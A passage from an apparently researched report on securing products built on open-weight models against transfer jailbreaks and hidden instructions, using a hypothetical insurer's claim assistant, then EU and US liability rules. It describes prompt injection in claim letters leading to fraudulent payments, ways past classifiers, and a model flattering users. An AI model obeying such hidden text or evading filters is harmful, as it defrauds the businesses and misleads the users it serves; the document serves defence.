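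| Output filter | The reply, sometimes with the request | Visibly harmful answers | Wrong answers that look normal |
| Tool permissions | The action requested | Any action outside the permitted list | Misuse of a permitted action |
| Log | A record of all of it | Repeat attempts | The first success |

Filters matter most against the subscriber who wants help with a crime, because that attack needs only text from the assistant and tool permissions don't affect it. Filters do little against the claimant, since most of them look for violence, hate or weapons, and a request for payment is none of these. Tool permissions matter most in that case.

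### Odd-text filters and safety reminders

The simplest input filter measures how improbable the text is to a language model and rejects anything that looks like gibberish. Tan and colleagues tested one against their strongest attack, PGP. They also tried two additions to the prompt, one that gives the model an example of a refusal and one that reminds it to follow its safety rules. These are the transfer success rates, averaged over five fine-tuned versions of each base:

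| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 67.2% |
| Odd-text filter | 69.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 67.2% |
| Refusal example | 67.4% | 74.0% | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Safety reminder | 64.8% | 73.6% | 86.0% | 62.2% |

The filter had no effect because PGP's inputs read like natural language. It should do better against attacks that produce gibberish, such as the one that extracted data from Le Chat. The two additions to the prompt lowered the attack success rate for every base model, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. They add only a few tokens, so Pellworth may as well use one.

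Tan and colleagues didn't test a trained safety classifier, the kind of filter most companies would now consider. Their results therefore don't show how much a good one would reduce PGP's success.

### Anthropic's classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples what harmful text looks like, so it can catch harmful input that doesn't look odd. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the most detailed published account of building one.

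The researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but not explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and replies that fit each rule. The researchers expand this set by translating and rewording the examples and adding known styles of jailbreak, then train two classifiers on it. One checks the request. The other scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold, so users can still see the reply as the model writes it.

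With both classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreaks not used in the training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype that refused harmless requests far more often, and offered up to $15,000 for success. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Pellworth should test both its filter and the filter's connection to its product.

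*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which uses less compute. Its main classifier reads the request and reply together, because some harmful replies look innocent on their own. This alone would have increased the compute needed, so a lighter check screens every exchange first and passes on only those that look suspicious. Suppose the main classifier uses 3 units of compute per exchange and the lighter check uses 1. If 10% of exchanges look suspicious, the average is 1 + (0.1 × 3) = 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 for running the main classifier on everything.

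In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on the model's internal states, the same kind of tool Tan and colleagues used to predict transfer. The model has already calculated those states, so the probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate model with 4 billion weights. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier.

| System | Added computing (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
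|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then main classifier | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then main classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly saves a lot of computing, but its gain in robustness is less certain because so few serious vulnerabilities were found. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original paper. But their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement doesn't come from the new design.

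Determined attackers have got past published filters. Expert testers defeated even the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. But the answers attackers get may be less useful. Two attacks of the kind that beat the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

All of these figures are Anthropic's own and cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary users write about anything close to these subjects, which helps keep false alarms rare. It would be much harder to filter for crime in general without blocking Pellworth's letters about arson and assault.

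### Guard models anyone can download

Pellworth can't buy Anthropic's classifiers for its own model, but it can download an open-weight guard model, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether text is harmful. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 of them on 79,331 prompts involving violence, hate, self-harm and similar subjects:

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
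|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, strict setting | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% |
| Qwen Guard, lenient setting | 47% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 25% | 7% |

Qwen Guard appears twice because it has a third label, "controversial". Counting that label as harmful nearly doubles the number of harmful prompts the model catches and multiplies its false alarms by almost seven. Much of the difference between guard models may likewise come from where each developer set the threshold.

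The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) and precision (the share of flagged prompts that were harmful). A chart in the same paper implies higher rates for every model except Qwen Guard (21% instead of 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard, for example), so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

Ordinary claim letters should cause fewer false alarms than the harmless prompts Harsh and colleagues used. They took all of those prompts from one collection and counted a prompt as harmless if its automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or lower. About four in five scored above 0.3, so the guards were mostly judging borderline text.

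The ranking of guard models changes with the test. *Exstill* (2026) describes a comparison that the maker of a competing guard ran on 72,229 items in six languages. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless items, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. So gpt-oss-safeguard was much more likely than Llama Guard 4 to raise a false alarm in this test, though it was among the least likely to do so in the other. The tester's wording of the policy may be part of the reason, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends using the model to check content against a written policy that the user supplies.

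Guards can also do much worse on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in training. But many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as business or research, so they may have been harder. With so few new prompts, the 33.8% could be off by about eight points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

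The guards are language models too, and two of them sometimes wrote the harmful answer instead of classifying the request. Pellworth's software should therefore treat any output from its guard other than "allow" as a block.

### Filtering letters about arson

A filter's accuracy depends heavily on how closely the harmless text resembles the harmful text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measures the share of harmful prompts that guards catch when their thresholds are set to flag 1% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma caught 80–95% when the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, but 15–31% when they sounded dangerous. WildGuard, another open guard, caught at least 97.5% in both cases. In Harsh and colleagues' test, however, it caught 74% of the harmful prompts and flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

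Extra material in the prompt can also change a guard's decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding retrieved documents to a request flipped input guards' decisions in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the guard. Most of the flips made a correct decision wrong. Pellworth's assistant adds policy clauses to almost every request, so the company should test its filter on complete prompts, including the clauses.

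Pellworth might instead use a general-purpose language model as the filter. Hu tested several models this way in *Safety-Flag*, using seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms, though several missed more of the harmful content outside the subjects their developers had listed.

Filters for prompt injection are even harder to compare. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) looked at six published defences for systems that connect models to tools. Only three reported a usable false-alarm rate, each measured in a different way, and no two results were comparable. A buyer can't tell from the published numbers which defence would best protect an insurer from an instruction hidden in a letter.

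### A million harmless requests

A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate blocks 10,000 of every million harmless requests. It would block 500 at Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, and 68,000 at the 6.8% that Llama Guard 4 had in the multilingual test, although real traffic probably contains a smaller share of difficult cases than a benchmark does.

Suppose the same traffic includes 100 attacks and the filter catches 90 of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also raises 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real. Staff who review these alarms will spend nearly all their time on honest customers, and may start dismissing alarms without checking them.

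A small company can handle wrongly blocked messages more easily. If Pellworth handles 1,000 letters a day and its guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, one clerk can review those ten letters in a morning.

A product can also send human reviewers only the cases the filter is unsure about. In Hu's tests, giving a reviewer the least certain half of the items lowered the average error rate on the other half from 26% to 15%. To get this improvement, however, the reviewer would have to read 500 of Pellworth's letters a day.

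### Do the layers multiply?

Suppose 70 of every 100 attacks beat the model, and an output filter misses 10% of attacks. If the filter is just as likely to miss an attack that beats the model as one that doesn't, the two layers multiply:

0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

Only 7% of attacks get through. If the filter instead misses half of the attacks that beat the model, the result is

0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

and 35% get through.

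To miss half of the attacks that matter and let 35 of these 100 through, a filter with a 10% miss rate must do much worse on this attacker's inputs than it did in the test that produced that rate. Overlap between the model's failures and the filter's isn't enough to explain the result, because if the filter misses only 10 attacks, at most 10 get through, even if the model fails on all of them. Young's results show that a filter can do much worse on new inputs, since Qwen3Guard-8B got 9% of the public prompts wrong and 66% of the new ones.

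The figures also describe single attempts, and a subscriber can make many. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 77% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who keeps trying small variations of one idea may keep failing for the same reason.

Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to detect. In the first example, the model refuses 30 of 100 attacks, the filter blocks 63 and 7 succeed, so the log shows nine blocked attacks for every success. If Pellworth suspends an account after a few serious blocks, most attackers will lose access before they find an input that works. Opening new accounts takes time and may require a new payment card. The log is much less useful against someone who has tested the input elsewhere first.

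### When the filter and the model share a weakness

Many open guards are themselves derived from other models. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Llama Guard and NVIDIA's NemotronGuard came from Llama models, ShieldGemma from Gemma 2, and Qwen3Guard from Qwen 3. If Pellworth builds its assistant on Qwen 3 and protects it with Qwen3Guard, an input that exploits a weakness both inherited from Qwen 3 could mislead the assistant and the guard.

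An attack is less certain to carry over from an assistant to a guard in the same model family than from a base model to a product built on it, because the guard does a different job. There is no particular reason to expect an attack computed to make the assistant comply to also make the guard answer "safe". Tan and colleagues didn't test their inputs on guards, so their transfer rates don't settle the question. Pellworth can avoid it at little cost by choosing a guard from another family.

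Adding a guard model doesn't solve the problem if the guard is also published. Anyone can download it, run it locally and discard every input it would block. As with the base model, keeping the guard's name secret helps only a little. Fine-tuning the guard on private examples should help more, though the private version may inherit weaknesses from the public one, just as the assistant does from its base model.

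Unrelated filters can make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from similar data. Cunningham and colleagues compared two separate classifiers and a probe, all trained for the same task. The two classifiers tended to rank attacks in a similar order, so combining them helped only modestly. The probe's ranking differed more, and combining it with one classifier substantially lowered the attack success rate.

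A second filter is therefore more useful if it works differently from the first. Pellworth could train a probe, which reads a model's internal states, because it has its own model's weights. But the probe might protect Pellworth less than Anthropic's probe protects Anthropic, because an attacker can study similar states in Pellworth's public base model, while the weights of Anthropic's model are secret.

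Output filters can look more effective than they are when the model's own safety training works. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that output filters rarely raised false alarms, largely because the models refused harmful requests and gave harmless answers to harmless ones. When a model's safety training failed, the filters didn't reliably catch the harmful text. To estimate how much a filter adds, Pellworth should test it on replies from attacks that have already got past the assistant's own safety training.

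### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Filters have to recognise an attack to stop it, but limits on what the assistant can do work even when nobody notices the attack. This makes limits the better defence against an instruction hidden in a letter. Mistral set such a limit when it stopped Le Chat from displaying images from outside links.

Under least privilege, the assistant gets only the access it needs for the current task. Pellworth could let it read only the claim the clerk is working on, and write emails but not send them. An attack could then spoil one draft but couldn't copy the insurer's whole customer list. This is less convenient for the clerk, because the assistant can no longer check whether the same person has claimed before, and someone has to send each email.

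Pellworth could also require a person to confirm risky actions. If the insurer makes 200 payments a day, checking them at a minute each takes more than three hours of staff time. People who approve 200 payments in a row may stop reading them. Requiring confirmation only above a certain amount would save time, but a claimant who guesses the limit could ask for slightly less.

Another model can select the actions that a person needs to see. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes one that checks an agent's actions against an editable written policy in about a quarter of a second. It classified 94% of 7,033 test records correctly, according to its developers, but its accuracy varied widely by task. In spotting security flaws in code, it was right 97% of the time on single functions but only 50% on pairs of functions, which is no better than guessing. A 6% error rate is too high for approving payments without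 a person, but it may be low enough for choosing which ones a clerk should read carefully. Such checks are cheap. The tests in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) used 1.43 million model calls, which cost about $944 in total, or less than a tenth of a cent each.

The strictest of these limits separates trusted from untrusted text. One model reads the letter but has no tools and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the date, the amount and a cause of damage chosen from a list. Ordinary software checks that each entry is valid, and a second model, which never sees the letter, uses the form to prepare the payment.

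The hidden line can still make the first model enter the wrong amount, but it can't pass a new instruction to the second model. The second model also receives nothing outside the form, so if the claimant mentions that she is in hospital and would prefer a phone call, that information is lost. Pellworth could add a free-text field for such details, but hidden instructions could then reach the second model through it.

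None of these limits stops the subscriber's jailbreak, which succeeds as soon as the harmful answer appears on the screen.

### What a small company can run

When a company hosts an open-weight model itself, no outside provider automatically supplies guardrails. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance described by Help Net Security recommends filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, partly because a company can update them faster than it can retrain a model.

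Pellworth can afford a guard model. According to *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard takes about 0.45 seconds and costs about $0.001 per response on one data-centre processor. Checking 1,000 letters a day, along with the draft for each, would cost about $2 a day if Pellworth pays only for the processor time it uses.

Speed is rarely an obstacle either:

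| Check | Time per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reuses the main model's calculations | 4 ms | *Harmful Intent* |
| Simple rules, then small classifiers | 33 ms | *Do You Really Need a GPU* |
| Guard with 7–9 billion weights, on a consumer graphics card | 50–90 ms | *Harmful Intent* |
| Guard with 8 billion weights that reasons without writing it out | 57 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Guard with 8 billion weights that writes out its reasoning | 792 ms | *RealGuard* |

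The figures come from different machines, and *RealGuard* (2026) reports on its developers' own product. The second row, from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), describes a system that handles about 98% of prompts on an ordinary processor and sends the rest to a larger model. The test prompts resembled the system's training data, so it might need the larger model more often for claim letters. In the same tests, an IBM Granite Guardian model caught 95.2% of attacks but also flagged 64.5% of harmless prompts, which would make it unusable at that setting.

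Pellworth should therefore test a guard on its own letters before letting it block anything. It can run the guard silently for a few weeks, count how many honest letters it would have stopped, and adjust the threshold. Anthropic did the same with its final system for a month. The other affordable measures need little or no machine learning: leaving out the payment tool, having a clerk approve each letter, limiting requests per account, and keeping a log that someone reads.

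### What a large company can add

A large company can write its own policy, train a private classifier on it, combine that classifier with a probe, and pay people to attack the combined system. Testing Anthropic's final system took an estimated 1,736 hours, about ten months of full-time work for one person, and a company would need to repeat some of that testing after every major change.

The error rate a company can accept also depends on its size. At Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate, a service that gets a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block about 500 of them, which a small team could review. At 1%, it would have to review 10,000 a day, which is a strong reason to pay for a better classifier. Pellworth would get only ten false alarms a day at 1%, so it would gain more from having the clerk check payments.

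## Who is responsible for a flaw inherited from the base model?

Suppose a claimant uses the public base model that Pellworth's model is built on to compute a hidden instruction for a claim letter. The instruction gets past Pellworth's model and filters, the clerk approves the draft without reading it closely, and the insurer pays €40,000 for a scratched car door. The claimant committed fraud and owes the money back, but has disappeared. The insurer will probably blame Pellworth, and Pellworth may want to blame the developer of the base model.

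### What each company could have done

The base developer could have trained the model to resist such attacks better before publishing it, and it can still publish an improved version, but it can't withdraw the old one. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after outside testers found that the closed model GPT-4o was flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its own documentation, according to Centrum.cz's *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic*, a Czech news article. The article adds that a developer can't make anyone switch to a corrected version.

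Pellworth could have tested the assistant with attacks computed on the base, removed the payment tool or chosen another base. It runs the only copy of its model, so any fix it makes protects all its customers at once. But the model, including any weakness in it, stays the same until Pellworth changes it. The Entrepreneur opinion article *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* presents the stability of open weights as an advantage, because a company that has tested a model on hundreds of its own cases doesn't want a supplier to alter it unexpectedly.

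The insurer probably doesn't know which base model the assistant was built on, but it controls its own payments and could have required a second employee to approve any above €10,000.

### The base developer's duties under EU law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for which models count. A model normally does if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A common estimate for language models is

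training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² floating-point operations. That is just under the threshold, so these duties might not apply at all to a model used in so many transfer experiments. Larger and newer models are usually well above the threshold.

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what this covers: the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Known attacks aren't on the list, though an attack that survives fine-tuning is arguably a limitation that Pellworth needs to understand.

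Pellworth may not be entitled to any of this. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as amended to July 2026, includes an exemption for models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. Their providers still have to publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, but they don't have to give downstream companies any documentation. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless it collects the data strictly for security.

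The exemption also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Providers of these models must test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, even if anyone can download the weights. A company that builds on one of the largest open models therefore has more legal support than Pellworth would have with a 7-billion-weight model.

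The exemption makes some sense, because Pellworth can download the weights and run its own tests. But those tests may miss flaws the base developer already knows about, such as an unpublished attack that worked before release.

A base developer can also avoid responsibility for the model in the EU by clearly excluding the EU market. If Pellworth then sells there anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat Pellworth as the model's provider, so it should read the licence before downloading the model. Without such an exclusion, according to PPC Land, the base developer keeps the duties for the model, and the company that integrates it is responsible for the finished system.

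### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission would also treat Pellworth as a provider if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

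Pellworth is far from this. Fine-tuning a model the size of Llama-2-7B with one pass over 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each would take 6 × 7 billion × 5 million = 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 1/400,000 of the number used to train the base model.

Cursor's case is different. If a modifier supplies a share s of all the computing behind the finished model, the original training supplied 1 − s, so the modifier crosses the line when

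s ÷ (1 − s) > 1/3, which means s > 1/4

Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing for Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from its own training, so its training used about three times as much computing as the base, or about nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the reported share from Cursor's training was 85%, which works out to 5.7 times as much computing as the base, or 17 times the threshold.

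This calculation illustrates the arithmetic and is not a legal finding. Cursor hasn't publicly explained exactly what it counted. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, and Cursor might argue that a coding model is one of them. The guidelines also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

If Cursor did become a provider, it would have to document only its changes and new training data. It would also have to publish a summary of that data. The Commission's template for the summary has an entry for the base models of a modified model, so customers could learn their names from a public document. But if the modified model had systemic risk, Cursor would have all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

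The threshold works badly for inherited flaws because it is based on how much a company changed the model. A developer who heavily retrains a model takes on several model duties, even though the retraining may have removed many of the base model's weaknesses, whereas one who lightly fine-tunes it keeps most of those weaknesses and takes on no such duties. The threshold suits the guidelines' purpose, which is to identify new models with new capabilities, but a company below it isn't necessarily a safer choice for a customer worried about transfer attacks.

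### Article 25 and high-risk uses

The Act's strictest rules are for high-risk uses, which include pricing life and health insurance for individuals but not drafting replies to claim letters. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. An insurer that began using Pellworth's assistant to set health premiums would therefore become responsible for the system.

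If Pellworth itself sold a tool for setting premiums, Article 25 would require it to have a written agreement with the suppliers of the tool's components. The agreement would have to set out the information, technical access and help that Pellworth needs to comply with the law. The 2024 text exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. Read literally, the article would therefore require an agreement with a base developer that may never have heard of Pellworth. A standard open-source licence would be a poor substitute, because it permits use of the model but doesn't oblige the developer to help.

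These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them:

| EU rule | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of vulnerabilities that attackers are using | 11 September 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
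| AI Act duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act high-risk duties for listed uses, such as insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

### Security duties for the finished product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 addresses the problem more directly because it covers flaws in components. A manufacturer must take care that parts from other suppliers, including free and open-source parts, don't make its product insecure. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must fix the problem in its own product and tell whoever makes or maintains the component, sharing any fix it has written.

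The Act covers hardware and software products and any remote processing they need to work. A service that customers use only through a website generally falls outside it. Pellworth's assistant might therefore fall outside it too if insurers open it in a browser, but not if Pellworth sells them a program to install. Cursor's editor is an installed program that relies on a model running elsewhere, so the model probably counts as part of the product.

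It is less certain whether a file of weights counts as a component. The Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses. A court could treat them as an inseparable part of the software, since the product does nothing useful without them. If it didn't, the manufacturer would still be responsible for the security of the whole product, but the duty to report a flaw to the component's maker would be harder to apply.

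Manufacturers normally have to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. The developer of a base model may stop supporting an old version long before then, which would leave the product developer to repair the weakness or switch to another base model.

Under the reporting rules, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must also inform affected users. These duties don't include warning other companies whose products are built on the same base model. Those companies would have to learn about the vulnerability from the authorities, the base developer or the news.

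### Who pays for the damage?

The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for defective products without proving negligence. It expressly covers software, including software that customers use over the internet. An injured person can claim from the maker of the finished product and from the maker of a defective component that caused the harm. The product's maker owes the injured person no less if an attacker exploited the defect.

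These rules would not help the insurer that lost €40,000, because only individuals can claim and purely financial losses don't count. The rules mainly cover injury, damage to private property and loss of private data.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to help patients manage their medicines, and an attack that carries over from the base model makes the product recommend a dangerous dose to a patient. The patient could sue the company, and might also be able to sue the base model's developer if it had supplied the model commercially. The developer could reply that the product's design was at fault, for example because nobody had limited the doses the software could recommend.

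The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company puts such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for a defect in the software, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. This protects a university group that publishes a model for research. The directive is less clear about a company that gives away a model's weights and also sells access to the model, since the free release helps to sell the paid service.

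The injured person would still have to show a defect, which is difficult when the evidence is a file of several billion numbers. A court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively hard and the claim is plausible enough.

The contract with Pellworth matters more to the insurer. EU financial rules require most insurers to manage risks from their technology suppliers. The insurer could ask Pellworth to name every base model it uses and give notice before changing one. It could also require Pellworth to test the assistant within, say, five days of learning about a new attack on the base model.

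### Licences, contracts and courts in the United States

American law relies more on contracts, and a typical open-weight licence gives the product developer very little protection. Under Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, companies can use and change a model commercially, but they receive it "as is" and the licence excludes most liability for damage. A company may offer its customers a warranty only on its own behalf, and must protect the original developers from any resulting claims. If Pellworth promised insurers that the assistant was secure, it would have no similar promise from the base developer to rely on.

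A paid arrangement could include support or a promise to report new flaws. Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI as a commercial partnership, but the terms aren't public.

A licence binds only the people who accept it, so someone injured by the product could still sue the base developer, though the obstacles are considerable. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" for liability purposes. They also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses outside a contract, which would be a problem for an insurer suing the base developer.

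Product liability claims might also reach the company that supplied the model. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims over a teenager's death to proceed against both the maker of a chatbot app and Google, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The plaintiff argued that Google had supplied its language model as a component and had taken a substantial part in building it into the app. The parties later settled, so the case never established whether Google was liable. The argument would be harder to make against a base developer that only published its model and had no further contact with the product's maker.

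State and federal rules fill only part of the gap. Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers both Pellworth and its base developer, but each can still argue that the other was at fault. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so it could pursue Pellworth if the company advertised security tests it had never run.

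In 2024 NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, listed the lack of clear accountability as a risk of open weights. It still recommended that the government study and monitor these models instead of restricting them, according to Venzke's *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024). The government has since considered tougher measures, including sanctions on Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Those measures were a response to accusations that the developers had stolen American research, and they would not settle who repairs a flaw in a model that Pellworth has already downloaded.

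### Should the product developer carry most of the burden?

Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that the risk depends on the model, how a company uses it and the safeguards around it. In joint guidance described by Help Net Security, they warn that a company that runs an open-weight model itself may have to supply controls that the provider of a closed model would have supplied. They advise such companies to keep watching for new variants of the model, new ways of misusing it and newly reported vulnerabilities.

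This fits the Pellworth case quite well, because the base developer could not have known that anyone would connect its model to a payment system. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation similarly argues in Cybernews that businesses must make sure the systems they deploy are secure. He adds that people can fix a vulnerability when everyone can see it.

Both companies have a commercial interest in this view. Microsoft sells hosting for open models, NVIDIA sells the processors that run them, and both publish such models. Their advice to deployers is still sensible, but it is weaker as an argument for exempting the base developer from responsibility, because a small company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

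Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes the wider case for open weights. It is the text of a July open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations, including Fireworks AI, Coinbase, SAP and Uber, had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that open models increase competition, give customers more control and let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely, and prefer protections against demonstrated harms.

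The argument about many teams is partly right. Tan and colleagues could study how attacks carry over only because they had the weights of eight base models. But publicly identifying a weakness doesn't fix the private products that share it, and the letter proposes no way to get a fix to them.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, didn't sign. In a reply Anthropic published in late July, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because developers can't withdraw them and guardrails are very hard to apply. He opposed banning them and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and doubts that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

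In October another Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, went further and claimed that open models carry more risk "by definition". Bergen and Mackenzie note in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks* that Anthropic was then facing more competition from such models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's interest in the argument doesn't make it wrong, but "by definition" claims too much, because a product built on an open model can be safer than one built on a closed model if it has better filters and can do less damage.

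Amodei's concerns also differ from Pellworth's. He worries mainly that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States. His second concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave in unwanted ways. The tests he proposes address this second concern by looking for dangerous capabilities and signs that a model pursues unwanted goals. A small base model could pass all of these tests and still give the products built on it a weakness that lets claimants cheat insurers.

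### The case for making base developers do more

Suppose a hundred companies build on the same model, and each would have to spend €30,000 to protect its product from a weakness that the base developer could mostly remove for €500,000. Together, the companies would spend €3 million, six times as much as the developer. Small companies might not spend the money at all.

The Commission's guidelines refer to the "particular role and responsibility" of model providers, because companies further down the chain depend on the information those providers give them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for stronger safeguards and clear thresholds for releasing weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open models need different rules from closed ones, partly because the usual protections often stop working after release. If so, the base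 developer has to do most of what it can before release.

There are good objections to holding base developers liable for everything that goes wrong. Many earn nothing from the companies that use their models, so the threat of lawsuits could persuade them to stop publishing weights. Stopping would not protect anyone who already has the weights. Product developers also cause some of the weaknesses. For example, fine-tuning can remove nearly half of a model's refusals.

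It would also be difficult to prove that a particular base was to blame. In Tan and colleagues' tests, attacks computed on an unrelated base often worked more than 60% of the time, so Pellworth's lawyers would have to explain why another company's model would have produced a different result. They could test this by running the claimant's instruction on several other fine-tuned models. If it worked only on models from Pellworth's base, the case for inheritance would be strong. If it worked on nearly all of them, the base developer could reasonably reply that it had supplied a normal model with a common weakness.

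A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. The law could require commercial developers of base models to test them against published transfer attacks before release, publish the results, accept reports of new flaws and announce any they confirm. Developers can do this without knowing who uses the model, and the cost is small compared with training a large model. Pellworth would remain responsible for deciding what its assistant may do with an insurer's money. The law could exempt university groups and small developers, as parts of the AI Act already do.

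### Why software's reporting system fits badly

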